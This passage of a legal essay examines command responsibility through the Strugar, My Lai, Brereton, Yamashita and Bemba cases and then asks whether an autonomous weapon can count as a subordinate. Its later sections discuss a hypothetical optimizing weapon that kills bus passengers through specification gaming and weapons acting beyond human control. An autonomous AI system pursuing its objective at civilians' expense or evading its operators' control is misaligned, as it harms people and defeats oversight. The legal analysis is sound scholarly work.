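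The judges next found that Strugar's order to take Srđ implied some shelling of Dubrovnik. Croatian guns in the wider city could fire on the attacking troops, and an officer of his experience knew that his artillery might have to answer them. But the order covered only "limited, specifically targeted and controlled responsive fire", and the prolonged and indiscriminate shelling of the Old Town went markedly further. In effect, the judges found that his troops had exceeded the order. They also cleared him of aiding and abetting the shelling, since the order had no substantial effect on preparations for a crime that lay outside it.

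Strugar could still have been guilty if he had known that the shelling was substantially likely, and the evidence for this was much stronger. His forces had shelled the Old Town in October and again in November, both times against orders. After the second shelling, Jokić investigated and identified Kovačević's battalion as a likely participant. The judges accepted that all this would have alerted Strugar to the risk, which they described as "not slight or remote" and "real and obvious".

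The judges still did not find a substantial likelihood of a repetition. In the earlier operations, in October and November, many units had advanced over several days on a wide front, with naval and air support. The attack on Srđ involved fewer troops, less ground and only a few hours. They thought these differences made a repetition somewhat less likely.

This is the weakest part of the judges' reasoning. Kovačević's battalion had the same captain as before and again had substantial artillery, and nobody had faced consequences for the earlier shelling. A smaller operation is safer only if the size of the earlier ones had caused the indiscipline, which the judges did not establish. Even so, the finding indicates how demanding the "substantial likelihood" standard is, since two earlier shellings of the same place under the same commander did not meet it.

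### What Strugar should have done

The same judges convicted Strugar under command responsibility, but only for what he failed to do from about 07:00. They thought that before the attack he knew his artillery might "get out of hand" again but had no reason to know that it would, though they called the question finely balanced. They also doubted that an investigation beforehand would have told him more. An explicit order to the artillery to spare the Old Town might have been wise, but in their view the law did not yet require one.

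Kadijević's call changed this. The protest came before the infantry had even reached Srđ, which indicated more shelling than Strugar could have expected by then. He should have found out at once what his guns were doing. He could have called Kovačević's observation post directly or sent a staff officer there by road. Jokić testified that Strugar had told him to stop the attack. The judges did not believe this, and added that such an order would not have cleared Strugar, since he took no reasonable steps to ensure that his troops received and obeyed it.

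Strugar also failed to punish anyone. Jokić ran an inquiry that the judges called a sham. The only officer Jokić removed had held temporary command of another battalion for one day, and his mortars could not reach the Old Town. Kovačević received a promotion eight days after the shelling. The judges sentenced Strugar to eight years in prison.

Prosecutors appealed because they wanted his liability to begin before the shelling started. They argued that the trial judges had wrongly applied the "substantial likelihood" test to command responsibility. A commander should not give an order that he knows is substantially likely to lead to crimes, and they said it would make little sense if he had no duty to take precautions when the risk was somewhat lower.

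In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2008), the appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had set the threshold of risk too high. Alarming information that put a commander on notice of a risk was enough, and Strugar had it before the attack. He knew about the earlier shellings, that Kovačević's battalion had probably taken part in them, and that it had artillery. He also knew that his troops had ignored orders to spare the Old Town and that nobody had punished them. He should have found out whether his subordinates understood the order to take Srđ and the existing prohibitions, and were inclined to obey them.

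The appeal judges therefore dated Strugar's liability from midnight at the start of 6 December. The longer period did not increase his sentence, because the trial judges had already counted the damage from the whole day. The appeal judges reduced the sentence to seven and a half years because his health had declined since the trial, not because they thought him less guilty. Two of the five judges dissented on his failure to punish, because they saw no proof that he had known the inquiry was a sham.

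### Substantial likelihood and reason to know

The two charges ask different questions about the same knowledge, as the Srđ case shows:

| | Ordering | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander must know | That a crime is substantially likely | Facts alarming enough to require an inquiry |
| When he must know it | When he gives the order | At any time while he can still prevent the crime, or afterwards if the charge is failure to punish |
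| What he did wrong | He gave the order anyway | He did not take the necessary and reasonable measures open to him |
| Strugar before the attack | Not proved | Proved on appeal |

The lower threshold for command responsibility is easier to justify when the duties are compared. A commander with a duty to supervise can still give the order, but he has to ask questions, repeat a prohibition or keep a closer watch. Strugar, for example, could have lawfully attacked Srđ if he had taken such precautions.

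"Reason to know" still requires more than a general awareness that soldiers commit crimes. ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Pavle Strugar* (2008), written for the press, requires only that a superior knew his subordinates "could commit crimes", which every commander knows. The full judgment requires alarming information, and the appeal judges illustrated the difference with two earlier cases.

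Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a detention centre, saw one of his guards beat a detainee after a failed escape. Seeing the beating did not prove that he knew of other torture there, but it could be alarming enough to require him to investigate. Amir Kubura, a brigade commander, knew that his men had plundered in June 1993 and had not punished them. The trial judges concluded that he must have known they were likely to do it again. The appeal judges thought this inference too automatic, and also relied on orders he received in November, when his men plundered again. In Strugar's case, the ICTY appeal judges said that soldiers are likely to take a failure to punish as acceptance, or even encouragement, which makes further crimes more likely.

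The appeal judges in Blaškić's case held that a commander is not liable merely for neglecting to acquire information, and refused to treat command responsibility as a form of negligence. The alarming facts must have been available to him, but if they were, he cannot escape liability by choosing not to follow them up.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, U.S. soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai, in South Vietnam, and the American courts-martial that followed dealt with a dispute over orders. Captain Ernest Medina commanded the company involved, and Lieutenant William Calley led one of its platoons. Calley testified that Medina had told the company the day before the killings to kill everyone in the village, and had pressed him by radio during the operation to get rid of the villagers he was holding.

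Medina admitted ordering his men to burn the houses, kill the livestock and close the wells, but denied telling them to kill civilians. He said his intelligence indicated that the women and children would have left for market. He recalled that when a soldier asked about them, he said not to kill women and children and to use common sense. Soldiers at the briefing disagreed about what he had said.

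In March 1971 a military jury convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers. The jurors did not have to decide whose account was true, because the judge had instructed them that any order to kill unresisting villagers in American hands was illegal. Obedience could excuse Calley only if he had not known this and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known it either. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973. Calley's life sentence was later cut to ten years, and he spent about three years in confinement, most of it in his own quarters.

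Medina's own trial followed in the summer of 1971. The prosecutors argued mainly that he had learned during the morning that his men were killing civilians and had let them go on. Their main case did not rest on his briefing. Medina maintained that he had realised too late what was happening. The judge instructed the jury that Medina was responsible only if he had actual knowledge and wrongfully failed to act, and that his presence at the scene was not enough. The jury acquitted him after about an hour.

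The two verdicts are consistent with the lieutenant having exceeded his orders, but neither jury had to find that he did. The rule applied to Medina was harder for the prosecution to meet than the one the ICTY later applied to Strugar. Medina had spent much of the morning just outside the village, within hearing of the gunfire. Under the ICTY's test, a court would have asked whether what he heard and saw was alarming enough to require him to go and look. The difficulty of proving what a distant commander knew also arose in the Brereton inquiry into killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan.

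### How far the pattern holds

These cases suggest that excess of orders can defeat the charge of ordering while leaving the charge of failed supervision in place, though only Strugar's case fits this pattern completely.

| Commander | Ordering | Failed supervision | Main dispute about supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaškić, for Ahmići | Conviction reversed | Conviction reversed | Whether he controlled the military police |
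| Strugar | Not proved | Convicted | When he had enough warning |
| Medina | Not the main case against him | Acquitted | Whether he knew in time |

None of the three commanders defeated the charge of failed supervision merely by showing that the crime was outside his order. Where that charge failed, the commander had contested his control over the troops or his knowledge of what they were doing. Three commanders are too few to support a general rule about outcomes, and the courts applied different law.

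The excess-of-orders defence can even help the prosecution with its second charge, because a commander who says that his troops regularly disobey him gives some evidence that he needed to watch them. Strugar's lawyers pointed out that he had forbidden attacks on the Old Town. But his troops had already ignored such orders, and he knew it, so the defence drew attention to one of the facts that should have alarmed him.

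A commander may reply that troops who never obey him are not under his effective control. Strugar did not cite his troops' earlier disobedience to argue this, but the appeal judges considered the argument on their own initiative. They rejected it because his troops obeyed him when an order mattered to him, and because he had the power to discipline them. In their view, he had chosen not to enforce the orders that protected the Old Town. Disobedience therefore helps a commander only if he could not have stopped it, and counts against him if he tolerated it.

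### If the second charge is unavailable

A few added facts make the bridge example resemble Strugar's case. Suppose the battalion's men have destroyed civilian vehicles at two other crossings in the past two months. The commander has read the reports, and nobody has faced consequences. He now sends the same lieutenant to the bridge. The road there is quieter, so he thinks another attack is possible but not very likely. He says nothing about civilian vehicles, and the lieutenant destroys the bus.

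A prosecutor would probably fail to prove that the commander ordered the attack, because the quieter road could keep the risk below a substantial likelihood under the reasoning of Strugar's trial judges. The prosecutor would have a much better case under command responsibility. Two earlier unpunished attacks are alarming enough to require an inquiry, and a one-sentence instruction about civilian vehicles might have saved the passengers.

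Suppose the weapon had destroyed the vehicles at the other two crossings under the same objective and constraint, and the commander then approved those settings again. He would know as much about the weapon as he did about the lieutenant, and the charge of ordering would be no easier to prove. If a court decided that a weapon cannot be a subordinate, he would also escape command responsibility, however alarming the reports were.

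The bus case also has no lieutenant to convict. Although the tribunal acquitted Strugar of ordering the crimes at Dubrovnik, it sentenced Jokić to seven years after he pleaded guilty, and it also indicted Kovačević. A conviction over the bus would depend on treating the commander as the user of a weapon, whose guilt before the International Criminal Court depends on the general mental element in its Statute.

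One response would be to lower the threshold for ordering when a weapon carries out the order. The objection from Blaškić's appeal would then apply again, since almost any weapon may kill civilians unlawfully and a commander would risk liability whenever he used one. The high threshold is easier to accept for human subordinates because command responsibility applies to many of the cases that fall below it. If the law offers no equivalent for weapons, courts will face pressure either to broaden the charge of ordering or to acquit commanders who ignored clear warnings.

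A prosecutor would also have difficulty with the timing of the commander's knowledge. Suppose the weapon destroys a bus at 02:00, the commander sees the wreck on his screen, and he leaves the weapon running until it destroys another at 04:00. The prosecutor cannot use what he learned at 02:00 to show that he ordered the second attack when he approved the settings the evening before. Command responsibility would cover those two hours if the lieutenant had carried out the attacks, just as it covered Strugar's conduct after Kadijević's call. For the weapon, the prosecutor would have to argue that leaving it switched on was a new decision to use it.

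## Judging the supervision of subordinates who choose their own means

The ICTY convicted Pavle Strugar because he had clear warnings about his artillery and did too little about them. A commander who lets subordinates choose their own means may receive fewer warnings, since he does not watch how they work. If this ignorance excused him, the officers who delegated most would be the least likely to be convicted. An Australian inquiry into killings in Afghanistan came close to accepting this excuse.

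### The Brereton report

In 2016 the head of the Australian Army asked the military's inspector-general (IGADF) to examine rumours that special forces had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, led the inquiry, and his team interviewed 423 witnesses. In IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), he found credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. Most of the victims were prisoners, and none of the killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle.

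Some patrol commanders reportedly made junior soldiers shoot a prisoner as their first kill. Soldiers also carried pistols, grenades or radios, known as throwdowns, and put them beside bodies so that photographs would show an armed fighter. Brereton did not decide whether anyone was guilty. "Credible information" is closer to reasonable grounds for suspicion than to proof, and he recommended that police investigate 19 people.

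A patrol was a small team under a sergeant or corporal. The troop, led by a junior officer, was the next level up, followed by the squadron and the task group. Brereton placed responsibility overwhelmingly on a few patrol commanders. In paragraph 28 he reported finding no evidence that any commander above them knew of the crimes or was recklessly indifferent to them. He also found no failure to take reasonable steps that would have prevented or detected them.

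He gave two reasons for not judging these officers with hindsight. Few people would have imagined elite soldiers murdering prisoners, so an officer who heard such a story would at first have disbelieved it. Detailed supervision was also "inconsistent with the theory of mission command", especially in special forces, where the army gives patrol commanders great independence.

Several working habits kept officers from seeing what happened:

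- The troop commander usually stayed at a distance, where he could coordinate air support but could not see what happened at the target, and he did not always go there afterwards.
- Drone operators turned their cameras away once the soldiers arrived, mainly to watch escape routes and approaches.
- Patrols often reported killings only after they had returned to base.
- Soldiers met to settle their account of a mission before their leaders briefed the squadron commander.
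- Staff on the base felt they had no right to question men who were risking their lives outside it.

Brereton thought each habit had a plausible reason and none was sinister in itself. Together, the habits meant officers learned only what the patrol commanders wanted them to know.

### White's criticism

In the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025), Samuel White, a legal scholar who trained as an infantry officer, attacked paragraph 28 and accused Brereton of turning a philosophy of leadership into "a kind of legal shield". In White's view, an army that practises mission command decentralises decisions but not accountability. A good commander gives one subordinate wide freedom and supervises another closely, which requires knowing both well. Mission command therefore gave the Australian officers a reason to know more about their men.

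White thinks a return to rigid control would be an even greater mistake. He blames the collapse of the conditions that mission command depends on, such as training, ethical leadership and mutual understanding. His argument is persuasive as an account of good command, but part of it goes too far as criminal law. He writes that if the systems for detecting wrongdoing fail, the failure belongs to the commander. Under that rule, a court could convict a diligent officer whose subordinates had lied to him convincingly.

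### A reply on Brereton's behalf

Brereton used mission command to judge which steps would have seemed reasonable at the time, not to argue that commanders had no duty to supervise. It was the second of his two reasons. He also wrote that trust has limits, and criticised commanders for "abandoned curiosity" about matters that should have attracted their attention. A Lowy Institute commentary defended him by pointing out that he held task group and subordinate commanders morally accountable for crimes they did not know about.

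The soldiers' lies also support his case, because an officer who asks questions and receives false answers has at least tried to find out. Staff at the headquarters above the task group found one report on a killing unsatisfactory, pressed for more information, and then recommended a formal inquiry. The soldiers deceived the inquiry officer as well.

This reply answers much of White's criticism, but it does not fully support the finding that no officer failed to take reasonable steps. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, published an early objection that concealment by small teams could not by itself explain why no officer knew. Three details in the Brereton report support this objection.

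One standard, which Brereton applied, is what a reasonably capable and careful officer of the same seniority would have done in a similar role and environment. If nobody in that environment questioned patrols' accounts, an officer who never questioned one could meet the standard. A unit's bad habits would then lower the legal standard for its officers.

By 2012 or 2013 some troop commanders suspected that their men carried throwdowns, weapons to plant beside the dead. They believed the soldiers did this to avoid awkward questions when a man they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Even if that was the reason, soldiers were falsifying evidence about people they had killed, and an officer could no longer rely on their photographs. Brereton thought the commanders' suspicion fell well short of a suspicion of murder. But the threshold in Strugar's appeal requires only that an officer have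 information alarming enough to oblige him to inquire, and faked evidence beside a body arguably meets it.

The late reports are even harder to excuse. Brereton himself found that reporting late broke with long-standing procedure and gave soldiers the opportunity to invent a story. An order to radio in every killing at once would not have limited the patrol's choice of methods, so mission command cannot explain why officers did not insist on it.

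Brereton found no consistent pattern of crimes in the 2nd Commando Regiment, unlike in the Special Air Service Regiment (SASR), which served in the same task group. He suggested that this was because the commandos' officers remained in practical command, but allowed that the commandos might only have kept their secrets better. Two regiments are a small sample, but the comparison gives some reason to think that officers in Afghanistan could delegate and still supervise.

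### What happened to the commanders

Brereton recommended a review of the decorations that commanders had received for the rotations in question. The Department of Defence (2023) reports that the defence chief began considering the matter in early 2021, paused that June at the minister's direction and later resumed. In September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced that a small number of officers would lose their awards.

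IGADF's *Inquiry into the Cultural Context* (2026), a follow-up published in October, examined the signs that commanders might have noticed. The investigators worked largely from Brereton's evidence because they did not interview his witnesses or people whom criminal investigators might need. They again attributed the crimes to the decisions of a few individuals, but also concluded that the SASR's internal controls had broken down over a long period and that misleading reports had reassured higher command. Many people had known about parts of this decline, yet little effective action followed.

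The investigators also found an "inversion of authority" in the regiment. The Queenslander's *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (2026) reports that sergeants and corporals dominated planning and operations, and that officers deferred to them. The follow-up described the use of throwdowns as widely known, and noted that enemy deaths were unusually high given how few Australians were being hurt. Some but not all commanders had noticed these figures and the rumours about them.

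These findings support White's explanation. An officer who has lost his authority to his sergeants is no longer delegating. In court he might argue that he lacked effective control over them, although he could still have reported his suspicions to his superiors.

No commander above patrol level has faced prosecution. Admiral Mark Hammond, the current defence chief, acknowledged this at a Senate hearing on 29 October 2026 and could not say what other consequences the officers had faced. He said commanders should be inquisitive, because "you get what you inspect, not what you expect".

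Investigators have brought few cases even against the soldiers themselves. *Statement by Director-General Chris Moraitis PSM*, from about the end of 2025, reports 53 investigations by the Office of the Special Investigator, which he heads. The office had stopped actively pursuing 38 for lack of evidence, and 14 were continuing. One had led to a murder charge against a former soldier, Oliver Schulz, whose trial is due to start on 8 February 2027.

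In April 2026 police charged a second former soldier, Ben Roberts-Smith, over the deaths of five Afghans between 2009 and 2012. The prosecutors' page on the case, CDPP's *Attorney-General (Cth) v Benjamin Roberts-Smith* (2026), lists five charges, three of which allege that he aided or procured a murder. The court has scheduled hearings on suppression orders for August 2027, so a verdict will not come soon. Both men have pleaded not guilty.

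So no criminal court has decided whether any of the killings was a crime. A prosecutor who charged an officer with failing to prevent a crime would have to prove that the crime took place, but would not have to name the killer, since international courts accept proof that members of a particular unit were responsible.

### Yamashita and the duty to find out

White compares the excuse in paragraph 28 with the defence of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944. His troops killed many thousands of civilians and prisoners. An American military commission in Manila sentenced him to death in December 1945, although the prosecution had not shown that he ordered the killings. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the Americans hanged him in February 1946.

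The comparison is inexact. Yamashita said that he had known nothing of the atrocities, that the American offensive had cut his communications, and that he did not fully control the naval troops who did much of the killing in Manila. He did not argue that he had wisely left his officers free to choose their methods. Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that the Americans had destroyed Yamashita's ability to command and then condemned him for not commanding.

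If anything, this difference helps White. The enemy kept Yamashita ignorant, whereas the Australian army chose the arrangements that kept its officers away from the target. But the scale of the crimes counts against White. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that crimes so widespread in space and time could show either that Yamashita knew of them or that he had failed in his duty to find out. Twenty-three hidden incidents over several years do not support the same inference.

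The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), kept the idea of a duty to find out. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable if he knew of his forces' crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of them. In 2009 ICC judges read "should have known" as a form of negligence. They held that a commander must take active steps to learn how his troops behave, whether or not he already has information about crimes. The court has not yet tested that reading in a final conviction.

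Australia adopted a different standard. Its Criminal Code requires that the commander knew of the crimes or was reckless about them, and Brereton's finding on "reckless indifference" follows that wording. The choice of standard can decide the case of an officer who delegated and heard nothing:

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove about knowledge | An officer who delegated, heard nothing alarming and did not ask |
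|---|---|---|
| Reason to know (ICTY) | He had information alarming enough to require an inquiry | Not liable |
| Should have known (ICC) | He was negligent in failing to learn of the crimes | Liable if a diligent officer would have found out |
| Recklessness (Australia) | He was aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably took it | Not liable |

None of the three standards contains an exception for mission command. Under the ICC standard, delegation can make the duty more demanding, because a commander who is not present has to arrange some other way of learning what his troops do.

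### What a distant commander must do

The ICC's main decision on the necessary and reasonable measures a commander must take concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese rebel movement. In 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president, and they murdered, raped and looted. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo.

He had warned his troops against misconduct, set up inquiries and had several soldiers tried for looting. The trial judges considered this grossly inadequate. They convicted him in 2016, and he received an 18-year sentence. They listed measures that can help prevent crimes, including training, reports on troops' behavior, orders aimed at particular crimes, and the removal of violent soldiers.

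In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, they held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. He may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, consider the effect on his operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that he can reasonably expect to work. To convict a commander, a court must identify what he should have done in the actual situation, not just what he could have done in theory. The majority also thought that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of a remote commander whose troops were in a foreign country.

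This decision is the best legal support for Brereton's approach. Under it, a prosecutor who argued that an Australian officer should have supervised his patrols more closely would have to name a specific measure and show that it was available and that a reasonably diligent officer would have taken it.

The appeal judges made allowance for distance because it can deprive a commander of power. Bemba's investigators would have needed the cooperation of another country's authorities. The Australian troop commander could not see what happened at the target either, but he had good communications and could have asked for reports during the mission. The squadron commander shared a base with the patrols and could pass any suspicions to a headquarters that could order an inquiry. An order to report killings at once would have been specific, easy to give and entirely within his power. Keeping a drone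 over the compound would have been a harder choice, since it might have left an escape route unwatched.

The prosecutor would have the most difficulty proving causation. Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze (2016), in *Command Responsibility*, note that Article 28, unlike earlier definitions, requires the crimes to have resulted from the commander's failure to control his forces properly. Prompt reports would probably not have saved the first prisoner, but they might have saved later ones by making it harder to agree on a false story. A court would need evidence that they would have had this effect.

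The decision's drawback is that a commander can describe almost any omission as the result of weighing advantages and disadvantages, and it is hard to prove afterwards that he never weighed them. Two of the five judges dissented, so later judges may well limit the majority's reasoning.

### Responsible command

A commander who cannot watch his troops depends on how well he has prepared them. Geoffrey Corn, a former U.S. Army adviser on the law of war, bases his account of the commander's duty on this preparation. In *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command* (2014), he notes that treaties since 1899 have recognised fighters as lawful combatants only if they serve under a responsible commander. He takes this to require military discipline that produces soldiers who will risk their lives on orders and who are also committed to the legal limits on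 their power.

The Japanese troops who captured Nanking in 1937 obeyed orders and fought effectively, but Corn does not regard them as a disciplined force in this sense. He argues that forces like theirs usually damage their own cause in the long run. His evidence consists of well-known examples, and he concedes that there are exceptions. The treaties impose the duty to prepare soldiers whether or not lawful conduct wins wars, so the duty does not depend on his argument.

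The killings in Afghanistan show why obedience is not enough. Brereton found that junior soldiers went along with them partly because the army had trained soldiers to carry out their superior's intent. Their closest superior was the patrol commander, whom new SASR soldiers regarded as a "demigod". A soldier who learns to serve his commander's intent without learning its legal limits may serve the intent of whichever superior is nearest. Some of those who complied have struggled with what they did ever since, which fits Corn's view that commanders must also protect their soldiers from moral harm.

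In *Improving Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in an Era of Maneuver War*, Corn and Smotherman (2025) discuss how to train junior leaders who must decide quickly and without asking their superiors. Lawyers traditionally describe the law of war as a balance between military necessity and humanity. Corn and Smotherman think this balance suits a headquarters planning an air strike better than a lieutenant in a firefight. They would teach the lieutenant to combine necessity with an expanded version of the duty of constant care that a 1977 treaty imposes to protect civilians during military operations.

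A lieutenant can act on this more easily than on an appeal to humanity, because it directs him to look for ways to spare the people around him. The proposal is a legal and ethical argument that still needs testing on soldiers. It would also have done little to prevent the killings in Afghanistan, because no witness Brereton met claimed to be unsure whether soldiers may kill prisoners. Better training mainly helps leaders who want to act lawfully but are unsure how. Commanders still have to find out what their subordinates do, because some leaders know the rule and break it.

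### The duties that remain

Delegation changes how a commander supervises. He no longer has to approve each method, but he keeps six duties:

- Selection: he decides who receives this freedom, and withdraws it from those who abuse it. Task group commanders in Afghanistan were poorly placed to do this, since each rotation brought them soldiers they had hardly worked with. Brereton therefore put more of the blame on the officers who had commanded the SASR in Australia.
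- Training: he makes sure that his subordinates know the law and can apply it under pressure.
- Clear limits: he names the crimes that are a real danger on this operation. The trial judges in Bemba's case distinguished orders meant to prevent particular crimes from merely routine ones. An order banning throwdowns would have been of the first kind.
- Reporting: he arranges to hear promptly what happened, and not only from the people whose conduct is in question. Brereton thought official helmet cameras might do more than any other single measure.
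- Response to warnings: he follows up complaints, odd figures and repeated phrases. In Afghanistan, report after report described the dead man as "manoeuvring tactically", and officers tended to dismiss complaints by Afghan elders as enemy propaganda.
- Punishment: he disciplines offenders or refers them to an authority that can investigate properly. ICTY judges held in 2008 that up to 60 days' detention was not enough on its own for murder and cruel treatment.

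A commander cannot make up for neglecting one duty by performing another. ICC judges held in 2009 that a commander who could have prevented a crime but did not remains liable even if he later reports it for prosecution. Not every lapse is criminal, however, because the tests of knowledge and reasonable measures still apply.

### Supervising the night at the bridge

Suppose the battalion commander spends the night five kilometres from the bridge. He does not have to watch the lieutenant or approve his targets. The commander has probably done enough if he has picked an officer with a clean record, trained the platoon, repeated the rule on civilian vehicles and asked for a report on each vehicle destroyed. At 02:00 the lieutenant falsely reports that he has wrecked a troop carrier. The commander has no reason to doubt the report, and the lie does not make him liable for the attack.

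At 03:00 a medic radios that the vehicle was a bus and that children are among the dead. The commander now has to find out what happened, even if he trusts the lieutenant and the lieutenant is offended by the question. If he decides to wait until morning and the lieutenant destroys a second bus at 04:00, he cannot defend himself in court by saying that mission command left the choice of means to the lieutenant.

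The reasons for supervising lightly are weaker when the weapon holds the bridge. Brereton excused officers partly because nobody expects elite soldiers to murder prisoners. A commander can't similarly assume that an optimizing weapon will spare a bus, because its settings give the passengers no value. Close questioning can also make soldiers trust their officer less and discourage their initiative, but inspecting a weapon's settings and records has no such effect. Only the need for speed still favors light supervision, because a weapon that had to wait for approval of every shot might let the enemy across.

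## Whether a weapon can count as a subordinate

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable only if someone under his control committed a crime, so neglecting to inspect a weapon's settings is not enough by itself. At the bridge, the commander saw the wreck of the first bus at 02:00 but left the weapon running, and it destroyed another bus at 04:00. To convict him of failing to prevent the second attack, a court would have to treat the weapon as his subordinate.

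Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that existing doctrine can cover such a case with some adjustment, while Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that it cannot. Both papers rely on many of the same statutes and judgments, and disagree mainly about what control means and whether the underlying crime needs a guilty mind.

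### Soldiers and weapons in one system of command

Buchan and Tsagourias write about software that attacks computer networks, but most of their argument would also apply to a weapon that fires shells. They turn to command responsibility because other forms of liability may fail when a weapon picks its own targets in a changing environment. Its commander may not have intended an attack on civilians, known that it would happen or helped anyone carry it out.

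Buchan and Tsagourias consider a soldier a subordinate because he works within a system of command and control. This system consists of the people, equipment, procedures and legal authority through which a commander plans operations, directs them and corrects mistakes. A soldier makes his own decisions, but the system limits them, and an autonomous weapon also makes decisions within limits that people set. Buchan and Tsagourias do not think it matters that the commander controls soldiers through personal contact and military institutions but controls the weapon by technical means.

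Spadaro objects that the law's wording refers to people. A 1977 treaty, the first to codify the doctrine, covers members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control". The Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates", which lawyers understand as human beings. She cites the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who argues that soldiers and weapons differ in kind because a soldier has legal obligations, while a weapon is an object, however sophisticated its behavior.

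Spadaro mentions a study in which personnel at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. She says these perceptions do not change a weapon's legal status.

The appeal to a system of command is also too broad, because the system includes equipment like army trucks, which nobody considers subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore have to rely on the weapon's ability to choose between actions and on the commander's control over it while it does so.

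### The ten signs of effective control

The trial judges in Bemba's case collected ten signs of effective control from earlier judgments. His acquittal on appeal did not depend on this list.

| Sign of effective control | Could it apply to a weapon? |
|---|---|
| 1. The commander's official position and actual tasks | Partly. An officer can be in charge of a weapon, as he can of any equipment. |
| 2. His power to issue orders, including orders to fight | Yes. He can set an objective and constraints and launch the weapon. |
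| 3. His capacity to ensure that his orders are followed | Partly. He can test the weapon beforehand, but may be unable to monitor it in action. |
| 4. His capacity to move units between commands | Partly. He can assign the weapon to another unit. |
| 5. His power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members of the force, and to start investigations | Partly. He can replace the weapon, remove it or have engineers examine it, but he cannot promote or discipline it. |
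| 6. His authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them | Yes, as long as he can communicate with the weapon. |
| 7. His independent access to the means of waging war, such as weapons and communications | No. The weapon is one of these means. |
| 8. His control over finances | No. The weapon does not depend on him for pay. |
| 9. His capacity to represent the forces in negotiations | No. |
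| 10. Whether he represents the ideology his subordinates share and has a public profile | No. |

Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that most of the signs apply. Spadaro thinks the list is largely anthropocentric, and notes that commanders also withdraw, replace and restrict ordinary weapons, but nobody calls those weapons subordinates. The seventh sign supports her view, because the judges listed weapons among the things that help a commander control his forces.

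However, counting the signs cannot settle the question, because they are evidence of control and a court does not need all ten. A platoon commander in a regular army has effective control over his platoon even though he has no say over finances and no public profile. If effective control meant only the ability to prevent harm, a commander would often have more control over a weapon than over his soldiers, but he would also have effective control over his own rifle. Spadaro's distinction between controlling a tool and controlling a person avoids this result and fits the list better.

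### When the commander loses control

The Bemba judges also named four signs that a commander lacks control: someone else has exclusive authority over the forces, the forces ignore orders, the chain of command works badly, or intermediaries stand in the commander's way. Buchan and Tsagourias consider how two of these, disobedience and intermediaries, would apply to a weapon.

In Buchan and Tsagourias's view, a weapon that acts differently from its instructions has processed the information differently and carried out the order in another way, rather than refused to obey. It therefore remains within the commander's system of control. The weapon at the bridge fits this description, since it destroyed the bus while pursuing the objective it was given. Buchan and Tsagourias would make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside the framework of command. On their theory, specification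 gaming would not free the commander from liability, although a court would still have to ask how much control he had in practice.

Programmers are possible intermediaries because they determine how the weapon behaves and may update it during an operation. Buchan and Tsagourias think programmers in the chain of command normally help the commander exercise control. In exceptional cases, a programmer outside the chain might share control with the commander and count as a commander too. Manufacturers and the officials who authorize a weapon would not count as commanders. Spadaro rejects the whole category because a person who develops, programs or operates a weapon controls a thing and is not its superior.

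The theory is hardest to apply to the weapons that prompted it. Buchan and Tsagourias use the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by making the centrifuges spin too fast while showing operators false readings. The plant had no internet connection, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it. They could not have stopped it from carrying out an unlawful attack, and so would have lacked effective control when supervision mattered.

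Speed can have the same effect. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, points out that even a commander who watches a weapon in real time cannot call off an attack if the weapon reacts faster than he does. Operators of swarms, which are large groups of machines that coordinate with one another, can change how individual machines respond but cannot control the swarm itself. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control becomes doubtful in such cases and would have courts decide each on its facts. Their version of the doctrine would therefore work best for closely supervised weapons and worst for those that act alone.

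They add that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon into an environment where he can neither control it nor predict its behavior. This is sensible advice, but a commander who ignores it is at fault for deciding to use the weapon and should be charged as its user. Command responsibility instead concerns what he failed to do while he had control.

The commander at the bridge can see the first wreck and has two hours to switch the weapon off, so loss of control is not the difficulty. If a court accepted that effective control can extend to machines, he would have it.

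### Knowledge and preventive measures

The second element, knowledge, causes less disagreement. Buchan and Tsagourias would hold a commander to the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard and would not accept as a defense that he did not understand the technology. But they expect him to know only what a reasonable commander could have known, which may be little if the weapon learns and adapts in the field. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, doubts that the standard remains meaningful when commanders neither control nor fully understand such weapons. That doubt does not help the commander at the bridge after 02:00, because by then he has seen what the weapon does.

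The two sides also largely agree on how a careful commander prevents harm. Buchan and Tsagourias want him to have the weapon tested, limit where and how long it operates, give it a list of protected targets and switch it off if necessary. They even suggest that a commander who has lost contact with a cyber weapon inside an enemy network may have to warn the enemy about it. Spadaro recommends training, limits on time and area, and reports on each attack, but she treats these as ways of supervising the soldiers who operate the weapon.

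A commander may also inherit a weapon that has already attacked civilians. International courts have refused to convict a new commander for failing to punish crimes committed before he took command, because he did not control the troops at the time. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with this rule, and think that a new commander who knows of an earlier attack must have the weapon corrected or withdrawn. Even under the existing rule, if he treated the weapon as a subordinate and used it again, he would have to prevent it from repeating the attack.

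### Punishing a machine

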